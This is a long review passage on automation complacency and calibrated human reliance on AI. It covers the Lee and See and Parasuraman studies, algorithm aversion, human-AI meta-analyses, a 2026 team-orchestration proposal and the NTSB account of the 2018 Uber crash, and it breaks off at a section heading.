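# Automation Complacency and Team Orchestration: Reducing Over-Trust and Under-Trust in AI

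## What complacency and calibrated reliance are, and what orchestration promises

Automation complacency is the drop in how carefully people check a system that is usually right. Someone who has seen an autopilot or a diagnostic program perform well a thousand times looks less closely the next time, even though it may be wrong that time. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, described the problem in cockpits and control rooms decades before today's AI. They also described the opposite problem, in which people reject a system that would have served them better than their own judgement.

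*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still cites for its definitions, gives examples of both over-trust and under-trust. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

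In team orchestration, one proposed remedy, a team working with an AI agrees in advance who checks what, when someone must question the AI's output, and who decides if a person and the AI disagree. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, claim that such rules reduce excessive trust, insufficient trust and complacency. Judging that claim first requires some definitions and a way to count these problems.

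### Complacency, bias, trust and reliance

Complacency means checking a system less than the risk of error warrants, because the system usually works. A person who checks little is not necessarily complacent, since very little checking is sensible if a system errs once in a million cases and the errors do little harm. The experimental literature explains complacency largely by where people's attention goes when other tasks compete for it.

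Automation bias means giving automated advice more weight than it deserves, which produces two kinds of error. Suppose a pharmacist uses software that warns of dangerous drug combinations. Approving a dangerous prescription because the software gave no warning is an omission error. Withholding a safe drug because the software gave a mistaken warning is a commission error. Complacency and automation bias often occur together, but a person can examine a case very carefully and still defer too much to the software.

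Parasuraman and Riley supplied the older and broader set of terms in 1997. "Use" is voluntarily switching automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which can appear as failures of monitoring or as biased decisions, so it includes both complacency and automation bias. "Disuse" is neglect or under-use. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effects on people, who are left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse gets less attention than the other terms, but it is the closest to orchestration because it concerns the design of the work rather than the operator's behavior. Parasuraman and Riley hold that it can promote both misuse and disuse.

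Lee and See's main contribution was to separate trust from reliance. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as a behaviour, the actual use of the system. Drawing on social psychology, they argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often keep operators from using automation they trust. An operator may have no time to engage an automatic controller, for example, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

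So a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for watching what people do. Lee and See describe a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which some participants used automation whose reliability stayed constant. Among them, people who scored high on a scale of complacency-prone attitudes detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%, the reverse of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using.

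Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Over-trust exceeds the system's capability, and under-trust, which Lee and See call "distrust", falls short of it. Lee and See also describe two finer properties of trust. Resolution is how sharply a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the system as a whole. A little arithmetic shows that resolution and specificity matter most.

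### Two rates of reliance

Suppose four people work with an AI that advises on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 80 of them. Rejecting its advice means giving the other answer.

| Person | Follows when the AI is right (80 cases) | Follows when the AI is wrong (20 cases) | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 80 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 80 |
| Never follows | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 20 |
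| Partly discriminates | 72 (90%) | 8 (40%) | 84 |
| Follows in 80 cases picked at random | 64 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 68 |

The person who always follows can do no better than the AI. The one who never follows throws away 80 correct answers to avoid 20 wrong ones. (Nobody contradicts a machine on principle, of course. A real refuser ignores the advice and scores whatever they score alone, agreeing with the AI often enough by coincidence. To tell such agreement from reliance, an experimenter has to record the person's own answer before showing the advice.)

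The last two rows matter most. Both people follow the AI in 80 cases out of 100, so a study that reported only how often people follow advice would show no difference between them. Yet one finishes four points above the AI, while the other, who follows it at random, finishes twelve points below. The random follower looks calibrated in a crude sense, following an 80%-accurate system 80% of the time, but lacks resolution, meaning any sense of which 80 cases to follow it in.

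It is therefore necessary to measure separately how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Too low a rate for correct advice is under-reliance, and too high a rate for wrong advice is over-reliance. Calibrated reliance means following correct advice often and wrong advice rarely, as far as the available evidence lets a person tell them apart. A training course or warning label that makes people more suspicious of all advice will lower both rates, so anyone who measures only the rate for wrong advice will report a success and miss the drop in use of correct advice.

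The condition for beating the AI can be written down. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the rate of following correct advice and b the rate of following wrong advice. The person's accuracy is then pa + (1 − p)(1 − b), and it exceeds p only if

(1 − p)(1 − b) > p(1 − a).

A person improves on the AI's results only if the errors they catch outnumber the correct answers they reject. The discriminating person above catches 12 errors and rejects 8 correct answers, for a gain of four. If the same person, with the same two rates, uses an AI that is right in 950 cases out of 1,000, they catch 30 of its 50 errors but reject 95 of its correct answers. They end with 885 right, where the AI alone would have had 950. They are as good as before at telling good advice from bad, but they now do worse than the AI alone because a much smaller share of its answers are wrong.

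Things may be worse than this, because the skill itself can fade. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) derives formal conditions under which a person and an algorithm together outperform either one alone, a result known as complementarity or synergy. Complementarity depends on each side's ability to identify and correct the other's errors. Across seven clinical case studies, the paper found that people corrected the algorithm less when it performed much better than they did, a pattern it calls the "dominance trap". Complementarity was still possible with some automation bias, provided that the person's errors and the algorithm's did not coincide.

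The obvious ways to help people tell correct AI output from incorrect output have a mixed record. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a review for people who design AI oversight, concludes that showing numeric confidence or feature-based explanations does not reliably improve calibration and can deepen over-reliance. It cites work on transparent multi-step workflows that reduced blind following but may have introduced under-reliance, a trade-off that a single measurement would miss.

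### Why people reject better advice

The standard account of under-trust is algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion*, where they set out to explain why people so often prefer a human forecaster to a statistical model with a better record. Models usually do have the better record; an earlier meta-analysis of 136 studies, which they cite, found that algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average.

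In their first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers for a business school. They saw data on real applicants, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted each student's later performance as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model built on the same data also made predictions. One group first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the outcomes, another saw the model's 15 forecasts and the outcomes, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

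Choosing the model was the better option in every group. In this task, the model's forecasts correlated with actual outcomes at 0.53 and the participants' at 0.16. Yet people who had seen the model perform were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Confidence in the model was also lower, averaging 2.49 on a five-point scale in the group that had seen the model perform and 3.04 in the group with no experience. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

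The pattern recurred when participants ranked US states by airline departures, a task in which the human forecasters' error was nearly twice the model's. It also recurred when participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, so vanity does not fully explain it, although people did seem more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves. In the first airline study, the effect was not statistically significant among those who had seen the model outperform the human, but it was significant in a replication with 1,036 people.

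In these experiments, participants who knew nothing of the model's record rightly had more confidence in it than in themselves. Watching it perform should have improved participants' calibration, but made it worse, because they saw the model err and lost confidence in it. In *The Next Generation of AI Won't Replace Humans* (Bittel, 2026), Aarti Singh, who co-authored the orchestration framework, similarly observes that a single robotaxi accident can break the trust that a good safety record had built.

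Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a second cause of under-trust. False alarms commonly lead to disuse when designers forget how rare the target event is. Suppose a detector catches every fault and sounds falsely in only 5% of normal cases. If one case in 1,000 has a fault, the operator hears about 50 false alarms for each real one. An operator might understandably get into the habit of ignoring the detector, but sooner or later this will cause harm when a fault is real.

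The influential 2015 experiments show people declining to adopt a good system, but do not measure either reliance rate. Participants had to use the model for all the paid forecasts or for none, so they could not follow it for one applicant and overrule it for the next. They were also students and online workers with at most ten dollars at stake and no particular expertise in what they were forecasting.

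### How people and AI have done together

If over-reliance and under-reliance were rare or small, most combinations of people and AI would beat either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether they do, using a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis reports 370 effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation.

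On average, the combinations of people and AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines gains and losses. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks that another team ran on the same interface. In one, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the pair 69%. In another, classifying birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This fits the arithmetic above, since a person working with a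 strong AI has few errors to correct and many correct answers to override by mistake.

In more than 95% of the systems in that meta-analysis, the AI made a recommendation and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments used a predetermined division of subtasks between the person and the AI. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the arrangement helps or hurts. The literature up to 2023 therefore contains a good deal of evidence about one person working alone with an AI's recommendation, but almost none about orchestrated teams.

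Two syntheses from autumn 2026 update this evidence. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search, screen and extract the newer literature on generative AI, which gave 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from the 171 effect sizes where the AI was also tested alone. The loss has persisted even though AI has improved. A new finding is that studies in which people and AI divided the labour showed better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as exploratory, since studies that divide labour may differ from the rest in other ways, and their own checks of the automated pipeline were small.

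Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants had mostly had no chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

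When participants got explanations from the AI but no feedback on whether its advice was right, the human-AI combination performed clearly worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its interval included zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so the comparison is between different studies with different tasks. Still, the poor average result may partly reflect how researchers designed their experiments, since people cannot learn which advice to reject if nobody tells them which advice was bad.

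### The orchestration proposal

Gonzalez and colleagues, whose fields include decision science, machine learning and organisational behaviour, published their framework in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026. They treat a human-AI team as a group that has to reason, remember and pay attention together. They call the part about complacency "attention and interrogation orchestration". The paper describes its five elements in a single dense paragraph, but they are easier to judge one at a time.

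The AI first triages incoming information by sorting data streams, flagging anomalies and showing people the urgent items. This saves people's attention but can lead to omission errors, because people may never see an item that the AI fails to flag. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that people who rely on the AI may stop monitoring actively and miss unusual cases.

People then question the AI's proposals, examine its assumptions, weigh competing values and decide when to override it. The interface is supposed to help by showing the AI's uncertainty and its reasons. The aim is to make questioning a duty of the role, so that it no longer depends on someone feeling doubtful.

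A confidence threshold decides which cases the AI hands over to a person. It is an escalation rule, a stated condition that sends a case to closer review, and its value depends on whether the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose the earlier AI, which is right in 80 cases out of 100, passes its 30 least confident cases to someone who is right 70% of the time. If those 30 contain 15 of the AI's 20 errors, the AI gets 65 of its remaining cases right and the person gets 21 right, for a total of 86. If the AI is just as confident when it is wrong, the 30 cases contain only about six errors and the team gets 77 right, fewer than the AI alone. The paper warns that AI systems can fail silently and with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions, and a threshold does not catch those failures.

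For critical actions, the team adds a concurrence requirement, so nothing happens until the designated parties agree. A wrong action then needs approval from more than one party, but a mistaken objection can also block good advice, which is a form of under-reliance. If the second party approves everything without checking, the requirement adds no protection.

The last step is the after-action review, in which the team goes over the outputs of both the people and the AI and learns from the errors. The thresholds and the interface change in response. Berger and colleagues' findings about feedback give this step some indirect support. Dietvorst and colleagues' findings point to a risk, because a review that dwells on the AI's mistakes could teach people to abandon a system that still outperforms them. A sound review would have to compare those mistakes with the AI's successes and the team's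 own errors. Even that may not be enough, since most participants who saw this comparison in the 2015 experiments chose the human.

The framework's separate principle of role partitioning defines who holds which decision rights. In the paper's example of loan approvals, the AI analyses the data and scores the risk, while human officers decide the borderline cases and communicate the decisions.

### What supports the claim

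Gonzalez and colleagues write that orchestration "reduces over- or under- trust (algorithm aversion) and curbs automation complacency" while using conspicuous errors for calibration. They state this without qualification and cite three works in the same sentence.

The 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues is good evidence that under-trust exists, but it did not test orchestration. Participants chose between two forecasters and were bound by that choice, with no triage, escalation rule or second person who had to agree. The study also provides no evidence about complacency, because no participant had the job of monitoring a system for errors.

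Another is *You & AI*, a 2023 book by Scherer and Candrian whose subtitle describes it as a guide to how artificial intelligence is shaping our lives. The third is a 2022 conference paper on human-algorithm collaboration by Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, which Gonzalez and colleagues cite only for the point about learning from conspicuous errors. They describe no experiment from either work in which a team performed the same task with and without orchestration rules, and their own paper is a synthesis that reports no data.

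They also cite the 2024 meta-analysis as support for the views that human-AI teams win only when the collaboration is well calibrated and that teams do best when people actively question the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues tested neither view. The factors they examined included the type of task, the relative strength of person and AI, explanations, displayed confidence and the division of labour, and the last three made no significant difference.

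The proposal could still be right. Its parts are plausible, some have a long history in aviation and medicine, and the authors concede that much of the evidence on human-AI complementarity comes from laboratories and small deployments. But the sentence about trust and complacency is best read as a hypothesis, and a rather demanding one, because a rule that makes people stop and doubt will tend to reduce over-trust by increasing under-trust.

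For each kind of structure, the first question is whether it makes people follow wrong advice less often without reducing how often they follow correct advice. The second is how much time and staff it requires, and what share of the AI's advantage the team gives up.

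## Monitoring a simulated aircraft system: the experiments that established complacency

The first laboratory evidence for complacency came from a flight simulator that ran on a desktop computer. Around 1990, people mostly used the term to explain incidents after the fact. NASA's coding manual for aviation incidents defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at the Catholic University of America, and several colleagues wanted to produce this lapse in vigilance under controlled conditions and count the failures people missed.

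*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 participants in all. An earlier technical report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), gives more detail on the first experiment, which involved 24 adults.

### Three tasks on one screen

Participants did three tasks at once, each in its own window. In the tracking task, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre. In the fuel task, they switched pumps on and off to hold two main tanks at a set level, while the pumps' flow rates varied and a pump occasionally stopped working. In the monitoring task, they watched four temperature and pressure gauges, whose pointers normally wavered around the middle of the scale. A malfunction made one pointer waver around a different point.

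Software handled the gauges most of the time. When it detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When it failed to detect one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the displaced pointer and press the key for that gauge. No failure of the automation triggered an alert, so the experiment could produce only omission errors.

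Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. Two groups of participants had automation with constant reliability. It caught 14 malfunctions in every block (87.5%) for one group and nine (56.25%) for the other. For the remaining participants, reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed 12 blocks over four sessions, and the experimenters switched the automation off for the last two blocks to simulate a total breakdown.

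The experimenters told participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel because the gauges were now automated. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

Parasuraman and colleagues expected constant reliability to do more harm than variable reliability. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and that routine then reinforces this view. Automation whose reliability stays constant should encourage this more than automation whose reliability changes.

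### What people missed

In the first ten minutes the two conditions did not differ significantly. From the second block on, people with variable automation detected significantly more failures in every block, and after the fourth block their detection rate exceeded 80%. The rate for people with constant automation stayed low. The 1993 paper reports that the problem began at about 20 minutes. Morrison's *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (1993) collects later papers from the same laboratory, in which people caught about 32% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, compared with over 75% when they monitored the gauges by hand.

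Several simpler explanations for the variable group's better monitoring don't fit the results. Both groups had been equally good at manual monitoring during practice, and they responded equally fast. The variable group did not neglect its other work either, since its tracking and fuel management were no worse. More surprisingly, reliability level made no significant difference within the constant condition. People with seven failures to catch in each block did about as badly as people with two. When the automation broke down completely, the constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group.

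Under constant reliability, people detected only 32% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, but overall detection also depends on how many the automation caught. Assuming that rate, a person using the better automation catches 14 malfunctions with the software's help plus 0.64 of the remaining two, or about 92%, far above the 75% that a person manages by hand. With the poorer automation, the total is nine plus 2.2 of the remaining seven, or 70%, which is slightly worse than having no automation.

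By the same arithmetic, users and software together can catch slightly more malfunctions when the software's reliability alternates than when it is consistently high, because the users stay more alert. Over two blocks, the alternating software catches 23 of 32 malfunctions, and users who detect 80% of the rest bring the total to about 30. The consistently reliable software catches 28, and its complacent users bring the total to about 29.

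This is hardly a reason to make good systems erratic. If software misses one malfunction in 1,000 and people catch 32% of those misses, 0.68 per 1,000 go undetected. If people caught 80% of an erratic system's misses, more malfunctions would still go undetected once the system missed more than 3.4 per 1,000. There is also little reason to think people would still catch 80% if failures were that rare.

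In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they detected the displaced pointers very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable. So the pointers were easy enough to see, and automation alone did not make people careless. The lapse appeared when other work competed for attention. Tiredness from long watching is also a poor explanation, since people who did nothing but watch did well. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025), a commentary, argues that attention fades over time whatever a person's expertise or motivation. That limit is real, but it is different from the one these experiments exposed. For anyone assigning roles in a team, it matters a good deal whether the person who checks the machine has other work to do at the same time.

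### Complacency as a matter of attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the studies that followed and proposed a model that explains complacency and automation bias together. The model starts with a person's tendency to rely uncritically on a particular system, which depends partly on the person and partly on how reliable and consistent the system has been. How much this tendency matters depends on workload. When manual tasks compete with the automated one, the person attends to them and looks less often, or less closely, at the raw information behind the machine's output. With no competing task, nothing draws attention away, which is how the model explains the second experiment of 1993.

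The person now has an incomplete picture of the situation. This usually has no consequences, because the automation is right most of the time. When it is wrong, the person may make an error of omission or commission, and in this model the same shortage of attention can cause either.

Each time someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one seems more reasonable. When they notice a failure, they trust the automation less and start paying attention again. But failures are rare, and an inattentive person misses some of them, so experience encourages skipping checks far more often than it discourages it.

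Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000), in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, built a simple neural network that reproduced the basic drop in monitoring, the benefit of variable reliability and the effect of task complexity. Because the network has no attitude towards automation, the simulation shows that ordinary learning could be enough to produce these effects, even if the operator is not smug or lazy. It does not prove that people work the same way.

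The 2010 review concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

The evidence on experts is limited. One paper in Morrison's collection compared eight experienced pilots with 12 non-pilots on the simulator. The pilots detected about 70% of malfunctions when monitoring manually and about 55% of the automation's failures. They did better than the non-pilots under automation, and their drop of about 15 percentage points was much smaller than the drop of more than 40 points in the 1993 figures. Expertise seems to have reduced complacency, but it did not eliminate it.

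Pilots can also follow bad advice. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the wing or the tail. Pilots made better decisions with a computer aid than without one when its advice was correct, but worse decisions when it was wrong, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that something did not fit. The harm was greater when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was.

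In one experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues told participants that an automated aid was fallible and that all the other instruments were completely reliable. Many participants still followed the aid when the other instruments contradicted it (recounted in Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009, *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*).

### When it makes sense not to look

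Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised the main objection to this line of research in 2000. A person with several things to watch cannot watch them all continuously. If one of them rarely goes wrong, the best strategy is to look at it rarely, and someone who follows that strategy will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. To prove it, an experimenter would first have to work out how often the person should have looked.

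Suppose an automated system fails in one case out of 100. A check takes one unit of effort and always reveals a failure. Missing a failure is as bad as spending either 50 or 200 units of effort.

| Policy over 100 cases | Total cost if a missed failure costs 50 | Total cost if a missed failure costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Check every case | 100 | 100 |
| Never check | 50 | 200 |

An operator who never checks has a detection rate of zero, whether or not the operator is complacent. If the penalty for a miss is 50, checking everything loses twice as much as it saves, so an operator who never checks is sensible and not complacent. If the penalty is 200, an operator who never checks loses twice as much as necessary and is complacent by any reasonable definition.

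In general, a check is worth making if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the probability of failure, d the chance that a check reveals it, L the loss from a miss and c the cost of the check. In the example, with d equal to 1, the break-even loss is 100. If a check reveals only 40% of failures, the break-even loss rises to 250, and never checking becomes the cheaper policy even when a miss costs 200. The formula also suggests why results from gauges do not carry over directly to an AI that writes reports. A glance at a gauge costs almost nothing, while checking a long document against its sources may take an hour and still miss the mistake.

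The objection has some force against the 1993 experiments. The published accounts specify no penalty for missing a malfunction or for a lapse in tracking, so the ideal amount of monitoring is unclear. The experimenters had also told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks. Alberdi and colleagues complain that the word "complacency" is a judgement on operators when the machine's design may be at fault. They cite research suggesting that some people know a tool is unreliable but rely on it anyway to save effort for other work.

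They also describe ways a tool can cause operators to miss problems even when no one trusts it too much. A sensitive warning system, for example, tends to produce many false alarms. Dealing with these takes time, so an operator under time pressure may not finish searching for problems the tool has missed. In that case, reducing false alarms might help more than lecturing operators about complacency, which would do little good.

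### Counting the checks

To answer Moray and Inagaki, researchers have to record when a person looks at the raw information. They also have to compare the number of looks with the number justified by the failure rate and the consequences of checking or not checking, but few experiments do both.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, developed a standard for judging how well people monitor a flight simulation of this kind. Their model assigns penalties to different ways of dividing attention and calculates which has the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to earlier experimental data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty than necessary. This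 is evidence against the idea that they missed failures simply because they were following a sensible plan.

But the same people became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this inconsistent with complacency, which should make monitoring worse as people get used to the machine. Their conclusion assumes that complacency grows. If complacency means checking less than the risk warrants, a person can be complacent at the start and gradually improve. Monitoring can also be inefficient because looks are badly timed, not only because there are too few, so the finding does not settle whether these people were complacent.

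Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin recorded what people checked while supervising the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis. The readings that could confirm or refute it were hidden, and clicking on one revealed it for ten seconds. For most faults, two to four readings were enough to verify the diagnosis, so the researchers could count the checks each person made and compare them with the checks needed.

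In two earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues summarise, the aid at some point gave a wrong diagnosis, which 21% and 75% of participants followed. Most of those who followed it had not checked every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, and only a minority of the participants who had checked them all made the mistake. This supports the attention model.

However, the 2012 experiments found that some people followed the wrong diagnosis even after opening the readings that contradicted it. Some seem to have discounted the contradiction, while others apparently looked at the reading without taking it in, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Both groups would appear diligent in a log of clicks or eye movements.

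The Berlin standard of full verification also differs from the optimal standard Moray and Inagaki asked for. Full verification means checking enough to be sure, while the optimal amount of checking depends on how much certainty is worth. Someone who skips a check on an aid that has never failed may be acting sensibly. A study that recorded checks and had known penalties for both checking and missing a failure would provide stronger evidence than either study does alone.

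The recorded checks allow a more precise assessment of training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people in one of two ways. Some saw the aid miss alarms during training, while the others were only told that it might fail. The first group later monitored for missed alarms more carefully and made fewer omission errors, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and followed wrong diagnoses just as often.

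The review's claim that training cannot prevent automation bias is too sweeping if it means that training has no effect on reliance. Experiencing a failure can help, but in this study it helped only with the same kind of failure. Too much training of this kind could also lead to algorithm aversion, because Manzey and colleagues found in their 2012 experiments that failures had a stronger effect than good performance.

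### Giving the task back to the person

The first structural remedy to come out of this research was to return the automated task to the operator for a while. In an experiment reported in Morrison's collection, 18 non-pilots worked on the simulator for nine ten-minute blocks. One group had automated gauges throughout. A second group monitored the gauges by hand during the fifth block and then got the automation back. The third group did the same only if their earlier detection rate had fallen below a set level, given as 57% in a companion paper.

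During the first four blocks, all three groups detected about 35% of the automation's failures. Two groups then did the task manually for one block, and afterward they averaged about 62%, well above the group with uninterrupted automation. Pilots also improved after a manual block. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) likewise concluded in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* that both the fixed schedule and the performance rule improved monitoring.

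The performance rule is a kind of escalation rule triggered by the person's own record. It worked about as well as the fixed schedule, but the comparison is weak because average detection was 35%, so most people in the third group probably fell below the threshold and received the same treatment as the second. The rule would also be harder to apply outside a laboratory, because calculating how many failures an operator missed requires knowing which failures occurred. An organisation would have to plant some failures or find them later in its records.

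The benefit faded over the following blocks. In another experiment, participants took the gauges back twice, in the fifth and eighth blocks, and detection stayed above its original level. Parasuraman and colleagues inferred that repeatedly returning the task to people could keep them alert for long periods, and that how often to do so should depend on the level of performance required.

Whether a manual period is worthwhile depends on how good the automation is, since the person works without it during that time. With the better of the two reliability levels from 1993, a person who detects 75% of malfunctions by hand would catch about 12 in ten manual minutes, whereas the person and software together would have caught 14.7. If the person then detects 62% of the malfunctions the software misses, rather than 35%, each later block gains only about half a detection. Making up the loss would take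 about 50 minutes at the higher rate, longer than the four blocks that followed the manual period in the experiment. With the poorer automation, the manual period loses no detections, and each later block gains almost two. Leaving the software running as a silent backup during the manual period would avoid most of the loss, but participants in these experiments had no such backup.

Taking over the task every ten minutes or so did not in itself harm performance. In the other experiment of the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, people alternated between manual and automated control in ten-minute blocks and performed no worse after the automation ended than before it began. Very frequent switching may harm performance, however. In a later study in Morrison's collection, participants switched the tracking task between manual control and two-minute spells of automation, between three and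 ten times in 20 minutes. Preliminary results suggested that performance fell as the number of switches rose, and that the drop was somewhat smaller when the person, rather than the computer, decided when to switch.

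## Adding a second person: the 2018 Uber crash, aircrew experiments and the EU two-person rule

An organisation can put a second person beside the operator instead of handing the task back to the operator from time to time. Nuclear plants, chemical plants and airlines have long worked this way. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing a self-driving car, also did so until autumn 2017, when it cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. About five months later, on 18 March 2018, one of those cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

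### The crash in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's sensor data and cameras. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's software was driving a modified Volvo at about 44 mph on a lit road at night. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

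| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision and holds back from braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
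| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer left |

The radar detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving into the car's path. Uber's designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks.

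Uber added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the operator received no alert that the delay had begun. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision when the delay ended, the software slowed the car only gradually.

Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

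That left the operator, whose job was to watch the road with her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car crashed about 23 minutes later. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, had no reprimands and had earned a performance reward at the end of 2017.

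The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone, and called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It listed contributing factors including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, as well as Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the drug-impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk.

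*Death By Uber 4*, by Green, says the board was right to stress that dozens of uneventful trips wear down vigilance, but finds it inexplicable that the board then named the operator as the probable cause. Like Alberdi and colleagues, Green also objects that the term "automation complacency" puts the fault in the operator.

The operator streamed a show for the whole trip, deliberately breaking a company rule that Uber dismissed people for breaking. She chose this distraction herself, whereas experimenters assigned the competing tasks in the simulator studies. But someone who expects the car to drive safely has less reason to put the phone away, so deliberate misconduct and complacency can occur together. Uber had good reason to expect such behaviour, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though supervisors seldom watched the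 video from the cameras that filmed them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

### Would a second operator have helped?

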